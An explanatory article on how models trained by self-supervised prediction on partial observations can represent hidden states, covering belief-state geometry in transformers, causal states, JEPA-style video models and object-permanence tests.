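# Simulators and self-supervised world models: how a model trained on partial observations can represent what it never observed

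## Partial observations, prediction and three meanings of "the whole"

Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict some parts of its data from other parts, without labels from people. Developers build large language models this way, along with many models of images and video. The data are always records of something larger. A newspaper article might cover a few hours of a strike that lasted months, and a frame of film might show one side of a street. Such a record is a partial observation, which shows some features of a thing and leaves out others that affect it. Some models trained only on partial observations still come to represent features that no single record contained. Explaining how this can happen, and how far it can go, takes both probability theory and experiments.

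Someone with a pile of photographs of one building, each showing a single side, can work out a good deal about the whole building, mostly from overlaps between the pictures. For example, a corner that appears at the right edge of one picture and the left edge of another shows how two walls join. If the pictures of the north and south walls shared no corner, roofline or neighbouring tree, nothing in the pile would settle how far apart those walls stand. A person who had seen other buildings could still guess the distance, but the guess would rest on an assumption about buildings in general.

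Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard formal description of this situation. A system has a state at each moment. The next state depends, usually with some element of chance, on the present state, any action taken and the environment. The observation depends on the present state and the environment, and may reflect only part of the state. A hidden state is the unobserved condition of a system that, together with the rule for how it changes, determines how likely each future observation is. "World model" is a looser term, which Zhu applies to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. For asking what a predictor has learned, it is more useful to define a world model narrowly, as an internal representation of a system's states and how they change,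 which the predictor uses to make its predictions.

### Learning by prediction

Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021) describes the general technique as predicting any hidden part of the input from any visible part. Its example is the sentence "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna". To fill the first gap well, a model has to give a high probability to "lion" and "cheetah" and a low one to "cat", which would be more likely if the sentence were set in a kitchen. Each of these is a conditional probability, the probability of a word given its context, written P(word | context). The missing words are the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data.

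A language model assigns conditional probabilities to text. Most current models predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

Training also needs a penalty for poor predictions, usually log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the word is "lion", a model that gave it a probability of one half incurs a loss of 1 bit, and a model that gave it one eighth incurs 3 bits. Suppose an event happens nine times in ten. A model that always gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.47 bits. Hedging at 0.5 raises the average to 1 bit, and overconfidence at 0.99 raises it to 0.68 bits because the loss is so large when the event doesn't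 happen. The average is lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency. Training to reduce log loss therefore pushes the model towards correct conditional probabilities, at least for the kinds of question that come up in training.

Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the average loss is also the number of bits per symbol that an efficient code needs to store the text with the model's help, so a better predictor is a better compressor. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this is central to modern AI, because the field's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor (or predictor) on a very large body of data.

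A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training then uses examples or rewards to turn it into an assistant or agent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that a base model's loss does not depend on the later reinforcement-learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Base models and post-training can improve at different times. OpenAI's figures for its base models show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the company's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning models. Since early 2026, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to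 Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. An assistant's good answer may therefore owe as much to post-training as to prediction from fragments.

An average over a large body of text also does not indicate which unobserved things a model represents. A much smaller example, in which a reader can check every probability by hand, is better for showing this.

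### Three switches in a row

Three switches stand in a row, and each is up half the time. Some records show the positions of switches 1 and 2, and the others show switches 2 and 3, so no record shows 1 and 3 together. Over a very large number of records, neighbouring switches agree 90% of the time. How often do switches 1 and 3 agree?

To answer this, we need to assume something about how the switches influence one another. We can assume that switch 3 depends on switch 1 only through switch 2, so once we know the position of switch 2, also knowing the position of switch 1 doesn't help us predict switch 3. The two agreements are then independent, so we can multiply their probabilities.

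| Switches 1 and 2 | Switches 2 and 3 | Probability | Switches 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | agree |
| agree | differ | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | differ |
| differ | agree | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | differ |
| differ | differ | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | agree |

All three switches agree with probability 0.81. Because a switch has only two positions, switches 1 and 3 also agree when both differ from switch 2, which adds 0.01 and brings their probability of agreeing to 0.82. Someone who sees switch 1 can therefore predict switch 3 with an average log loss of 0.68 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, even though no record includes both switches.

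The figure of 0.82 depends on the assumption as well as the records. Suppose instead that a concealed rod joins switches 1 and 3, so that they always match, and that switch 2 matches them nine times in ten. Both kinds of record would look exactly as they did before, but the correct answer would be 1.00. The records alone therefore do not determine the whole, and more records of the same two kinds would not help.

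There is a second catch, which concerns the learner. Even where the assumption holds, a model that trains on these records never has to predict switch 3 from switch 1. Its log loss contains terms for the neighbouring pairs and none for the distant pair, so training does not penalise a wrong answer about 1 and 3. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, studied what follows from this. They took a chain of variables in which a learner sees only adjacent pairs, and added to the loss a term that favours spreading probability evenly. The best predictor under that combined loss gives every value of a distant variable the same probability when asked directly. In the case of the switches it would answer 50%. If it estimates switch 2 first, and then switch 3 from switch 2, its answer lies between 50% and the true figure, and is therefore always closer to the truth than the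 direct answer. The calculation behind the detour is the one in the table, written in general form as

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. It is valid when B makes A and C independent.

Prystawski and colleagues then tested the idea on small language models. Each model learned about an artificial world of 100 two-valued variables, linked at random. Most of the training samples relevant to the test contained only a cluster of variables close together in the network, and 25 chosen pairs never appeared in the same sample. After training, the researchers had the models estimate the probability of one member of such a pair given the other. The models were more accurate when they first generated values for other variables. This benefit disappeared when the clusters grouped variables with little influence on each other, and generating irrelevant variables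 as intermediate steps did not help either. When the clusters did follow the real influences, a model that generated intermediate values needed less than a third of the training to reach the same accuracy as a model that predicted directly and had seen the relevant pairs together in nearly complete records.

The researchers had chosen networks in which distant variables were strongly related, because weak relationships would have left little to find. The experiment therefore shows that chaining can work, but not how often distant variables are so strongly related in ordinary data. Text has some of the structure that chaining needs. In the researchers' example, an encyclopedia's page on France includes the capital's name but usually not the city's climate, which is on the page for Paris. A model that writes down "Paris" before answering a question about the climate of France's capital can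 combine two facts that it encountered separately.

### What "the whole" can mean

People who claim that a model gets closer to the whole than its data do may have any of three achievements in mind.

One is inferring the hidden state of the case at hand. Suppose an observer looks at the row of switches today and sees that switches 1 and 3 are up, but cannot see switch 2. Either sighting alone would make it 90% likely that switch 2 is up. Together, under the same assumption as before, they make it 0.81 / 0.82, or nearly 99%, likely. The result is a probability distribution over what the observer cannot see in this row on this day. For a system that changes over time, such a distribution is called a belief state.

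Recovering the general rule behind many cases is a different achievement. Here the rule is that each switch matches its neighbour nine times in ten and depends on the rest of the row only through that neighbour. Anyone who has the rule can calculate that in a row with a fourth switch, switches 1 and 4 will agree 75.6% of the time. A learner that had stored only the number 0.82 for switches 1 and 3 could not calculate this. Zhu makes a related point about agents in unfamiliar surroundings. Even an agent that can see the physical state completely has to learn how the environment works, and its record of past changes helps it do so.

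The last meaning is combining sources to outperform each of them. Suppose one clerk keeps all the records of switches 1 and 2, and another keeps all the records of switches 2 and 3. Neither clerk can use their own records to predict switch 3 from switch 1 better than a coin toss, but a model with both sets of records and the right assumption can do better. A claim that a model outperforms its sources needs a task, a measure of success and a source to compare against, and it may hold on some tasks but not others.

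Evidence for one of these achievements is not necessarily evidence for another. Someone who knows the rule of the switches perfectly but has not looked at the row today has only a 50% chance of guessing the position of any given switch. The average of several people's guesses at a weight can be more accurate than every individual guess when their errors cancel, even if none of them has a theory of what makes things heavy.

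In practice, the gap between predicting accurately and representing the rule that generates the data has caused the most trouble. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets in orbit. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (a measure of fit whose maximum is 1) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to output the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law, so the test gave no sign that the model contained the rule that generates the orbits.

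Prediction can still lead to the rule. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) kept the planetary orbits but changed the learner. They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of coordinates cut into thousands of bins, and added noise to the positions it trained on so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how much of the past it could use. With a long stretch of past positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, much as Kepler had, but with only the most recent positions it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. The difference came from inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The short window builds in the premise that the distant past affects a planet's next position only through the recent past. This is the same kind of premise that led from two sets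 of incomplete switch records to 0.82.

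## How predicting the next observation leads a model to track a hidden state

In the example of the switches, switch 1 gave no further information about switch 3 once the switch between them was known. A hidden Markov model makes a similar assumption about a system that changes over time. Given the system's present state, what happens next doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The model consists of a set of hidden states, a set of symbols and a table of probabilities. At each step the system emits one symbol and moves to its next state. For each present state, the table gives the probability of every combination of symbol and next state. An observer sees only the symbols, which for a language model are tokens.

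*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple process as an example. The process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and repeats this cycle. The hidden states are the three positions in the cycle: "0 next", "1 next" and "random bit next". Someone who knows the rule but starts watching partway through has to work out the position from the symbols.

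### Updating a belief state

When a new symbol arrives, the observer's correct new belief state is

η' = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1).

Here η is the old belief state, a row with one probability for each hidden state, η' is the new belief state, and x is the symbol that has just appeared. T(x) is a square table with one row and one column for each hidden state. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a system in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying η by T(x) therefore gives, for each state, the probability that the system emitted x and is now in that state. The bold 1 at the end of the formula is a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds these probabilities. The total is the probability the observer gave to x before seeing it. Dividing by this total makes the new probabilities add up to 1, as in Bayes' rule.

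Suppose the observer begins with even odds over the three positions and sees a 1.

| Position before | Probability before | Chance of emitting 1 | Product | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 next | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | (impossible) |
| 1 next | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | random bit next |
| random bit next | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 next |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by this total gives a probability of 2/3 for "random bit next" and 1/3 for "0 next". If the following symbol is also a 1, the process cannot have been at "0 next", so the second 1 was the random bit and the process must now be at "0 next". Working through the other possibilities in the same way shows that three symbols are always enough to determine the position, and an observer who has determined it always knows the position from then on.

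Finding the position lowers log loss. An observer who has found it predicts two symbols out of three with certainty and has a loss of 1 bit on the random one, for an average of 0.33 bits per symbol. An observer who knows only that 0 and 1 are equally common averages 1 bit per symbol, and one who uses only the latest symbol averages 0.92. The positions do not appear in the data, but a model must compute something that distinguishes them to reach a loss of 0.33 bits.

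### Beliefs that differ only about later symbols

Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol and still disagree about the one after it.

| Symbols seen so far | Belief state | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the symbol after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | even odds over all three positions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | even odds between "0 next" and "1 next" | 1/2 | 1/4 |
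| 0, 1 | certainty of "random bit next" | 1/2 | 1 |

A model could treat these three cases alike if it only had to predict one more symbol, but in training it has to go on predicting the symbols that follow. Shai and colleagues argue that if two histories imply different distant futures, they will eventually require different predictions of the next symbol. A model that no longer distinguishes the two histories by then will predict worse.

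This argument is stronger for recurrent networks than for transformers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed number of values. To predict as well as possible, it has to keep in those values everything from the past that will matter for later predictions. Attention gives a transformer access to earlier tokens at every step, so it can recompute a distinction when it becomes relevant.

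Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that accurate next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state in a transformer's final layer. They add a second training task, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its present one and the next token. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, the transformer must hold a belief state, because its present internal state is then enough to give the probabilities for the next token, update the state and repeat to the end of the sequence. Ordinary training does not include this second task, so experiments are needed to determine whether it produces belief states in transformers.

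### Finding belief states inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. The training data contained only the symbols. The researchers had written the process themselves, so they could calculate the correct belief state for every possible input.

A belief state over three possibilities can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one hidden state, and the centre means all three are equally likely. Each new symbol moves the point according to the update formula. For Mess3, the points reached by all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. Mess3 has only three hidden states, but an observer can pass through infinitely many belief states about them.

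The researchers then looked for this pattern in the transformer's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a sequence. The final layer produced 64 of these numbers at each position. The researchers used linear regression to find the weighted sums of them that came closest to the three correct probabilities. When plotted, these sums formed the fractal. It emerged gradually over training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest.

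The researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs to check whether a regression with 64 numbers to combine could produce a fractal from almost anything. The shuffling preserved the overall shape but broke the link between each input and its correct belief. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the original result depended on information in the activations about each particular sequence.

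In Mess3, belief states that are far apart also give different predictions for the next symbol, so a network that represented only its next prediction could produce much the same picture. A process called Random-Random-XOR distinguishes such a network from one that represents belief states. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations of these belief states closely followed the distances between the correct belief states (R² of 0.95), and followed the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). The network had retained information about later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

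No single layer, including the final one, contained that information. The researchers recovered it only by combining the activations from all the layers. This fits the warning from Teoh and colleagues, since the final layer has to produce only the next prediction and can drop distinctions that do not affect it.

A successful regression shows that information is present, but not how the network computes or uses it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines the computation in transformers trained on a family of similar processes. The update formula works through a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas attention handles many positions in parallel. The researchers modified the equations for optimal prediction to account for this parallel processing, and the modified equations predicted the networks'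 attention patterns and the arrangement of their activations in detail. The researchers concluded that the networks carry out a partial, parallel form of Bayesian updating.

### Keeping track of many things at once

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states. A text depends on many unobserved things, such as who is speaking, how formal the occasion is and what has already happened in the story. If there were 20 such factors with three possible values each, a belief state over all the combinations would need about 3.5 billion numbers, while a separate belief about each factor would need only 40 in total.

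Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these arrangements a transformer learns. They ran five small processes side by side and combined the five outputs at each step into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had parts. Representing all the combinations would have needed 242 dimensions, while representing the five processes separately would have needed 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. Each process had its own small set of directions, with little overlap between the sets. Larger networks with ample room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

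Keeping a separate belief about each of the five processes loses no information as long as the processes are independent given the tokens seen so far. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five processes, but the observer cannot distinguish it from a random one, which carries none. What a token suggests about one process therefore affects how far to trust it about the others. The best predictor now has to represent how the processes depend on one another as well as a belief about each.

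The networks still began by separating the factors. Within a few hundred training steps they were using about 10 dimensions, whatever the level of noise, even though this made their predictions less accurate than they could have been. With a lot of noise they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy, but with little noise they stayed at about 10. This is an inductive bias towards representing the world as separate parts. The bias makes it more plausible that a network of ordinary size could track many hidden variables, but the network may also miss connections between them.

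The experiment provides less evidence about whether the networks represent information about outputs after the next one. In all five processes, the belief state corresponded exactly to a prediction for the next output, so the results concern how a network arranges its beliefs. The evidence that a network retains information relevant only to later tokens still comes from Random-Random-XOR.

### Looking for belief states in natural language

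Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary English, so researchers have no correct belief states to compare with a model's activations. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. While one language model wrote, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens before changing to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A second, smaller transformer then learned to predict the resulting text, with no information about the nudges.

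Jerpelea could calculate what an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing model and the ring would believe about the active direction. Such an observer identifies the direction correctly 76% of the time. A linear readout of the smaller transformer's activations was correct 58% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for random guessing, and it fit the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49.

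Much of this success did not depend on the rule for how the direction changes. Jerpelea trained another transformer on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. When tested on text that followed the ring, it reached an R² of 0.41. In a long stretch with one active direction, the words alone provide enough evidence to identify it. Knowing the ring helps mainly after a change, when it narrows down the possible new directions. In line with this, the two transformers did equally well before the first change in each document. The first transformer did contain some trace of the rule, since its average activations for the eight directions fitted a circle better in the true order of the ring than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

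Large language models trained on ordinary text can also infer hidden quantities, at least in controlled prompts. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the curve, although the prompt never stated its average or spread. When the average suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the predictions moved quickly to the new average but became much more spread out. They took about 300 tokens to narrow again, as one would expect if the change had made the model less certain.

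Sarfati and colleagues also altered the activations. The activations for different averages lay along a curve, and moving them along it changed the average of the model's predictions while largely preserving the spread. Moving them in a straight line made the spread too wide. Interventions like this provide evidence that the model uses the representation, which a readout alone cannot. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for models reading stories. Linear readouts of the activations predicted how the models' judgements would change as a story went on, and altering the activations steered those judgements. No one can calculate what an ideal observer would believe about a story, so the readouts tested what the models would do, not whether their beliefs were correct.

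Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a large model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, for belief states without choosing the hidden variable in advance. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson then grouped related features and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle, or the equivalent shape with more corners, as beliefs about a few alternatives would. The search found 13 candidate groups.

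A triangle can also appear by accident if each feature responds to a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed for points near the corners or points in the interior, and two of those five passed for both. None of the three control groups, which Levinson built from random features, passed for either.

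In the causal test, Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text that followed fitted that corner's description. Only one candidate both passed the predictive test and had a good steering score, 0.42 compared with 0.36 for the best control group. The other four that passed the predictive test did not get the causal test, because the judging model could not reliably recognise text from their corners even without steering. The count is therefore low partly because the candidates were hard to label and partly because belief states are scarce.

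The successful candidate seems to concern grammatical person, with corners for third-person, first-person and second-person text, but even for this candidate the evidence is weak. The judging model could hardly recognise the second-person corner. The predictive advantage held only near the corners, and the best single feature predicted better in the interior. Yet a belief state ought to be most useful in the interior, where points represent uncertainty between the alternatives. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they are much weaker than the evidence from artificial processes.

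### What a perfect predictor can leave out

A model can predict perfectly without representing everything about the system behind its data. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, identify what it must represent by grouping together all histories that give the same probabilities to every possible future. They call these groups causal states, though "causal" here means only that one thing tends to follow another. Knowing which group a history belongs to is enough to predict the future as well as the complete history would allow, a property called predictive sufficiency. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that any other summary that predicts equally well must draw at least the same distinctions, so the causal states are the simplest summary that keeps all the information useful for prediction.

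Predicting the next observation doesn't require a model to track hidden facts that have no effect on the observations. Suppose the repeating process produces its random bit by tossing a coin, and that someone chose either a red coin or a blue one at the start. If both coins are fair, the colour never affects the output, so an observer's belief about it stays at even odds forever, and a model that ignores colour can predict as well as any other.

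Now suppose the blue coin gives a 1 on 60% of tosses. The colour then affects future symbols, so a perfect predictor has to take account of it, and a long record will eventually reveal it. But even knowing the colour for certain would reduce the average log loss by only about 0.002 bits per symbol, whereas finding the position in the cycle reduces it by about 0.67 bits. A real model can therefore come very close to the lowest possible loss without representing the colour, however much the colour matters to people.

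The requirement also depends on how far ahead a model has to predict. A model needs the full set of causal states only if it must predict futures of every length. If it had to predict just a few symbols ahead, it could merge some of them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) analyses the extreme case, in which only the next token counts, and proves that a network can predict that token perfectly while part of its internal state drifts at random, as long as its output layer ignores that part. The drift is harmless while the network keeps receiving real tokens. It can become a problem in systems that run for several steps on their own internal states without producing text, because the error can grow with every step.

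*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) extends the theory to systems that respond to an agent's actions. It proves that merging states with identical consequences reduces all world models built only from past actions and observations to the same minimal model. Therefore, no learner inside an environment can distinguish it from another that produces the same observations with the same probabilities for every sequence of actions, even if the two work differently.

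## Filling in what is not shown in images, video and interactive environments

A photograph of a street doesn't show what is behind the parked cars. A video shows more as the camera moves, but at every moment some things are hidden behind others or outside the frame. A network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images or clips can predict either the missing pixels or a more abstract description of them.

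### Predicting the missing pixels

A masked autoencoder divides an image into small square patches and hides some of them. One network, the encoder, processes the visible patches. Another, the decoder, uses the result to fill in the hidden ones. The training loss is the average squared error,

L = (1/n) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

where n is the number of hidden patches, xᵢ is the list of true pixel values in patch i, x̂ᵢ is the network's guess, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences. VideoMAE, a version for video, works on small blocks that span two frames and first adjusts each block to a standard brightness and contrast.

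When several answers are possible, training with squared error favours their average, even if that average never occurs. Suppose a hidden patch of a tree is equally likely to be dark (0) or light (1). Guessing either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing a grey of 0.5 gives only 0.25. Reconstructing images pixel by pixel therefore tends to blur them, as Karlsson, Carballo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Predictive World Models from Real-World Partial Observations*. A language model doesn't have this problem because it gives a separate probability to every possible token, and can put half on each of two very different words.

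### Predicting a representation

In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the network predicts a representation of the hidden part, meaning a list of numbers that another network computes from it. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, introduced a version for still images, I-JEPA. Each training step goes as follows:

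1. A target encoder processes the whole image and produces a representation of every patch.
2. The program picks four target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, and one large context block. It removes from the context block any patches that overlap the targets.
3. A context encoder processes what remains of the context block.
4. A predictor receives the context encoder's output and the position of each target block, and predicts the representation of every patch in that block.

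The loss is again a squared distance,

L = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝᵢ − sᵢ‖²,

where M is the number of target blocks, the sum runs over all their patches, sᵢ is the target encoder's representation of patch i and ŝᵢ is the predicted one. V-JEPA, the version for video, uses absolute differences instead of squares and usually hides the same regions in every frame of a clip.

A masked autoencoder predicts pixels, which training can't change, but a JEPA predicts the output of an encoder that changes during training. This can lead to what researchers call collapse, where both encoders give the same output for every patch of every image. The predictor could then always be right and the loss would be zero, but the representation would contain no information.

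I-JEPA avoids collapse by updating its two encoders differently. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the loss, but it never adjusts the target encoder for this purpose. The target encoder's weights θ̄ instead follow a running average of the context encoder's weights θ:

θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ.

If α is 0.999, each step moves the target encoder a thousandth of the way towards the context encoder. Training therefore has to reduce the loss by better predicting targets that still differ from patch to patch, because it can't directly make the targets easier to predict. Assran and colleagues found the running average essential, but it does not guarantee success, since a constant output would still have zero loss. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) stopped training V-JEPA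 before the adjustments became too small, because otherwise the encoders would have partly collapsed.

The encoder's freedom to discard information makes collapse possible, but it is also the reason for the design. No one can work out the position of every leaf on a tree from the rest of a picture. The encoder can represent all the possible arrangements as foliage, so that the predictor incurs no loss for not knowing which one is correct. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives the example of a street scene in which V-JEPA learns to represent the cars and ignore the leaves. Proponents argue that a network that doesn't have to predict such details can devote more of its capacity to objects and events.

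Results on image recognition support predicting representations of the hidden parts of an image rather than their pixels. Assran and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the representations from two networks of the same size: I-JEPA, which predicts representations, and a masked autoencoder, which predicts pixels. The I-JEPA classifier identified 79.3% of images correctly and the masked autoencoder's 77.2%, although I-JEPA had made fewer than a fifth as many passes through the training images. However, a detail can be both hard to predict and important. If an encoder discards a small object in someone's hand because the object rarely helps with prediction, the predictor can't recover it later.

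### Object permanence as a test

To predict that an object will reappear from behind a screen, a video model has to represent the object while it is hidden. Object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist when out of sight, is therefore a good test of whether the model tracks a hidden state. Psychologists test infants for it by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never emerges, and measuring how long they look at each.

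Garrido and colleagues adapted this method for V-JEPA. They gave it the opening frames of a clip, had it predict the representation of later frames, and measured the distance between its prediction and the representation of the actual frames. They called this distance surprise. The clips came in closely matched pairs, one possible and one impossible. V-JEPA passed if its surprise was greater for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%. It had been trained only on ordinary videos, not for this test.

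V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which uses simulated scenes; 66% on GRASP, which covers more physical properties; and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. On object permanence, smaller versions of V-JEPA averaged 86%, 71% and 72% on the three tests, compared with 51% to 54% for untrained networks. The trained versions did not significantly outperform untrained networks on solidity or collisions. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still scored above 70% on each property in IntPhys. In a separate comparison, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online, though both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

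Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about videos in words. The other three models did little better than untrained networks. The researchers concluded that the key to V-JEPA's success was predicting in a learned representation space. The comparison is suggestive, but VideoMAEv2 was trained on different data, and the question-answering models were asked to pick the impossible clip because the researchers could not measure their prediction error in the same way.

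Later work gives reasons for caution about these scores. For each property, Garrido and colleagues used the number of opening frames that gave the best result, though they reported that always using two frames lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. *Time-JEPA* (2026) retested the original V-JEPA on GRASP with two frames and measured an average of 50.7% over eight properties, with 56.5% on object permanence. Further training on video raised the object permanence score to 65.9%, and a version that also learned from physical time series reached 70.1%.

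It is also uncertain what causes V-JEPA's surprise. An object that suddenly jumps across the screen breaks a law of physics, but Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod point out in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* that it also departs from the low-level patterns of natural video. A surprise score averaged over a whole scene cannot distinguish a response to the violation from one to something elsewhere, so *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) measures prediction error only where and when the violation is visible. On the other hand, *GEOPHYS* (2026) found that signals computed from a video model changed soon after an object wrongly appeared or vanished, in line with recordings of human brain activity.

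V-JEPA 2, a successor trained on more than a million hours of internet video, also represents appearance much more clearly than physical possibility. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) trained simple readouts on its representations. The readouts identified which of four visual styles a clip had with about 98% accuracy, but distinguished possible from impossible events with only about 58% accuracy.

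### Examining the hidden region

A model's surprise at the end of an impossible clip is only indirect evidence of what it represented while the object was hidden. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) examined V-JEPA 2's predictions for the hidden region itself. They drew simple scenes with a ball, then hid only the strip of the frame containing it. The predictor filled in a representation of the strip, and they recorded whether it was closer to the encoder's representation of the scene with the ball still there or with the ball gone.

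The table gives the percentage of 60 scenes in which the prediction from one of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2 was closer to the version with the ball. The lower rows give results for the same model after further training on ordinary video clips, in which part of the picture often disappeared partway through and stayed hidden until the end.

| Scene | Just hidden | After 0.27 s | After 0.53 s | After 1.07 s |
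|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Moving ball, further training | 100% | 95% | 95% | 57% |
| Stationary ball, further training | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The original model soon lost the moving ball. It did even worse when a box closed over the ball and carried it along, with only 5% of predictions favouring the ball after half a second. Yet for the 3.5 seconds after the box closed, a simple readout of the encoder's representation of the box showed with at least 91% accuracy whether the box contained a ball. When the researchers applied the same readout to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. A trace of the ball remained in the output, but it was too weak to make the prediction resemble a scene with one.

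V-JEPA 2's training may explain why the predictor uses so little of this information. When a region is hidden in every frame but its surroundings are visible, the predictor can often fill it in from what surrounds it at that moment, without using earlier frames. Consistent with this, when Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the original training, one of the three model sizes kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two still lost it almost immediately.

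Training can correct the problem, at least in simple scenes. After 3,000 further steps on artificial scenes with boxes, the predictor represented the carried ball in every test scene. But the training biased it so strongly towards persistence that it could keep representing a hidden ball even when the end of the clip showed that the ball had gone. The same training raised its IntPhys score from 84% to 93%, but training on similar scenes without the box exercises, or on scenes in which nothing moved, raised the score just as much. A higher IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at tracking hidden objects.

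### Predicting the result of an action

The models described so far predict what comes next as a spectator would. An action-conditioned world model also takes actions as input, and predicts the next observation from the history of observations and actions:

ôₜ₊₁ = f(o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ).

*Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning* (Garrido, Assran and colleagues, 2024) treats masked training as a simple case of world modelling, because hiding part of an image is an action whose effect the network learns to undo. The paper extends the idea to changes in colour and sharpness. A network given a description of the change could usually pick out the correct result from 256 candidates, but a network without the description could not.

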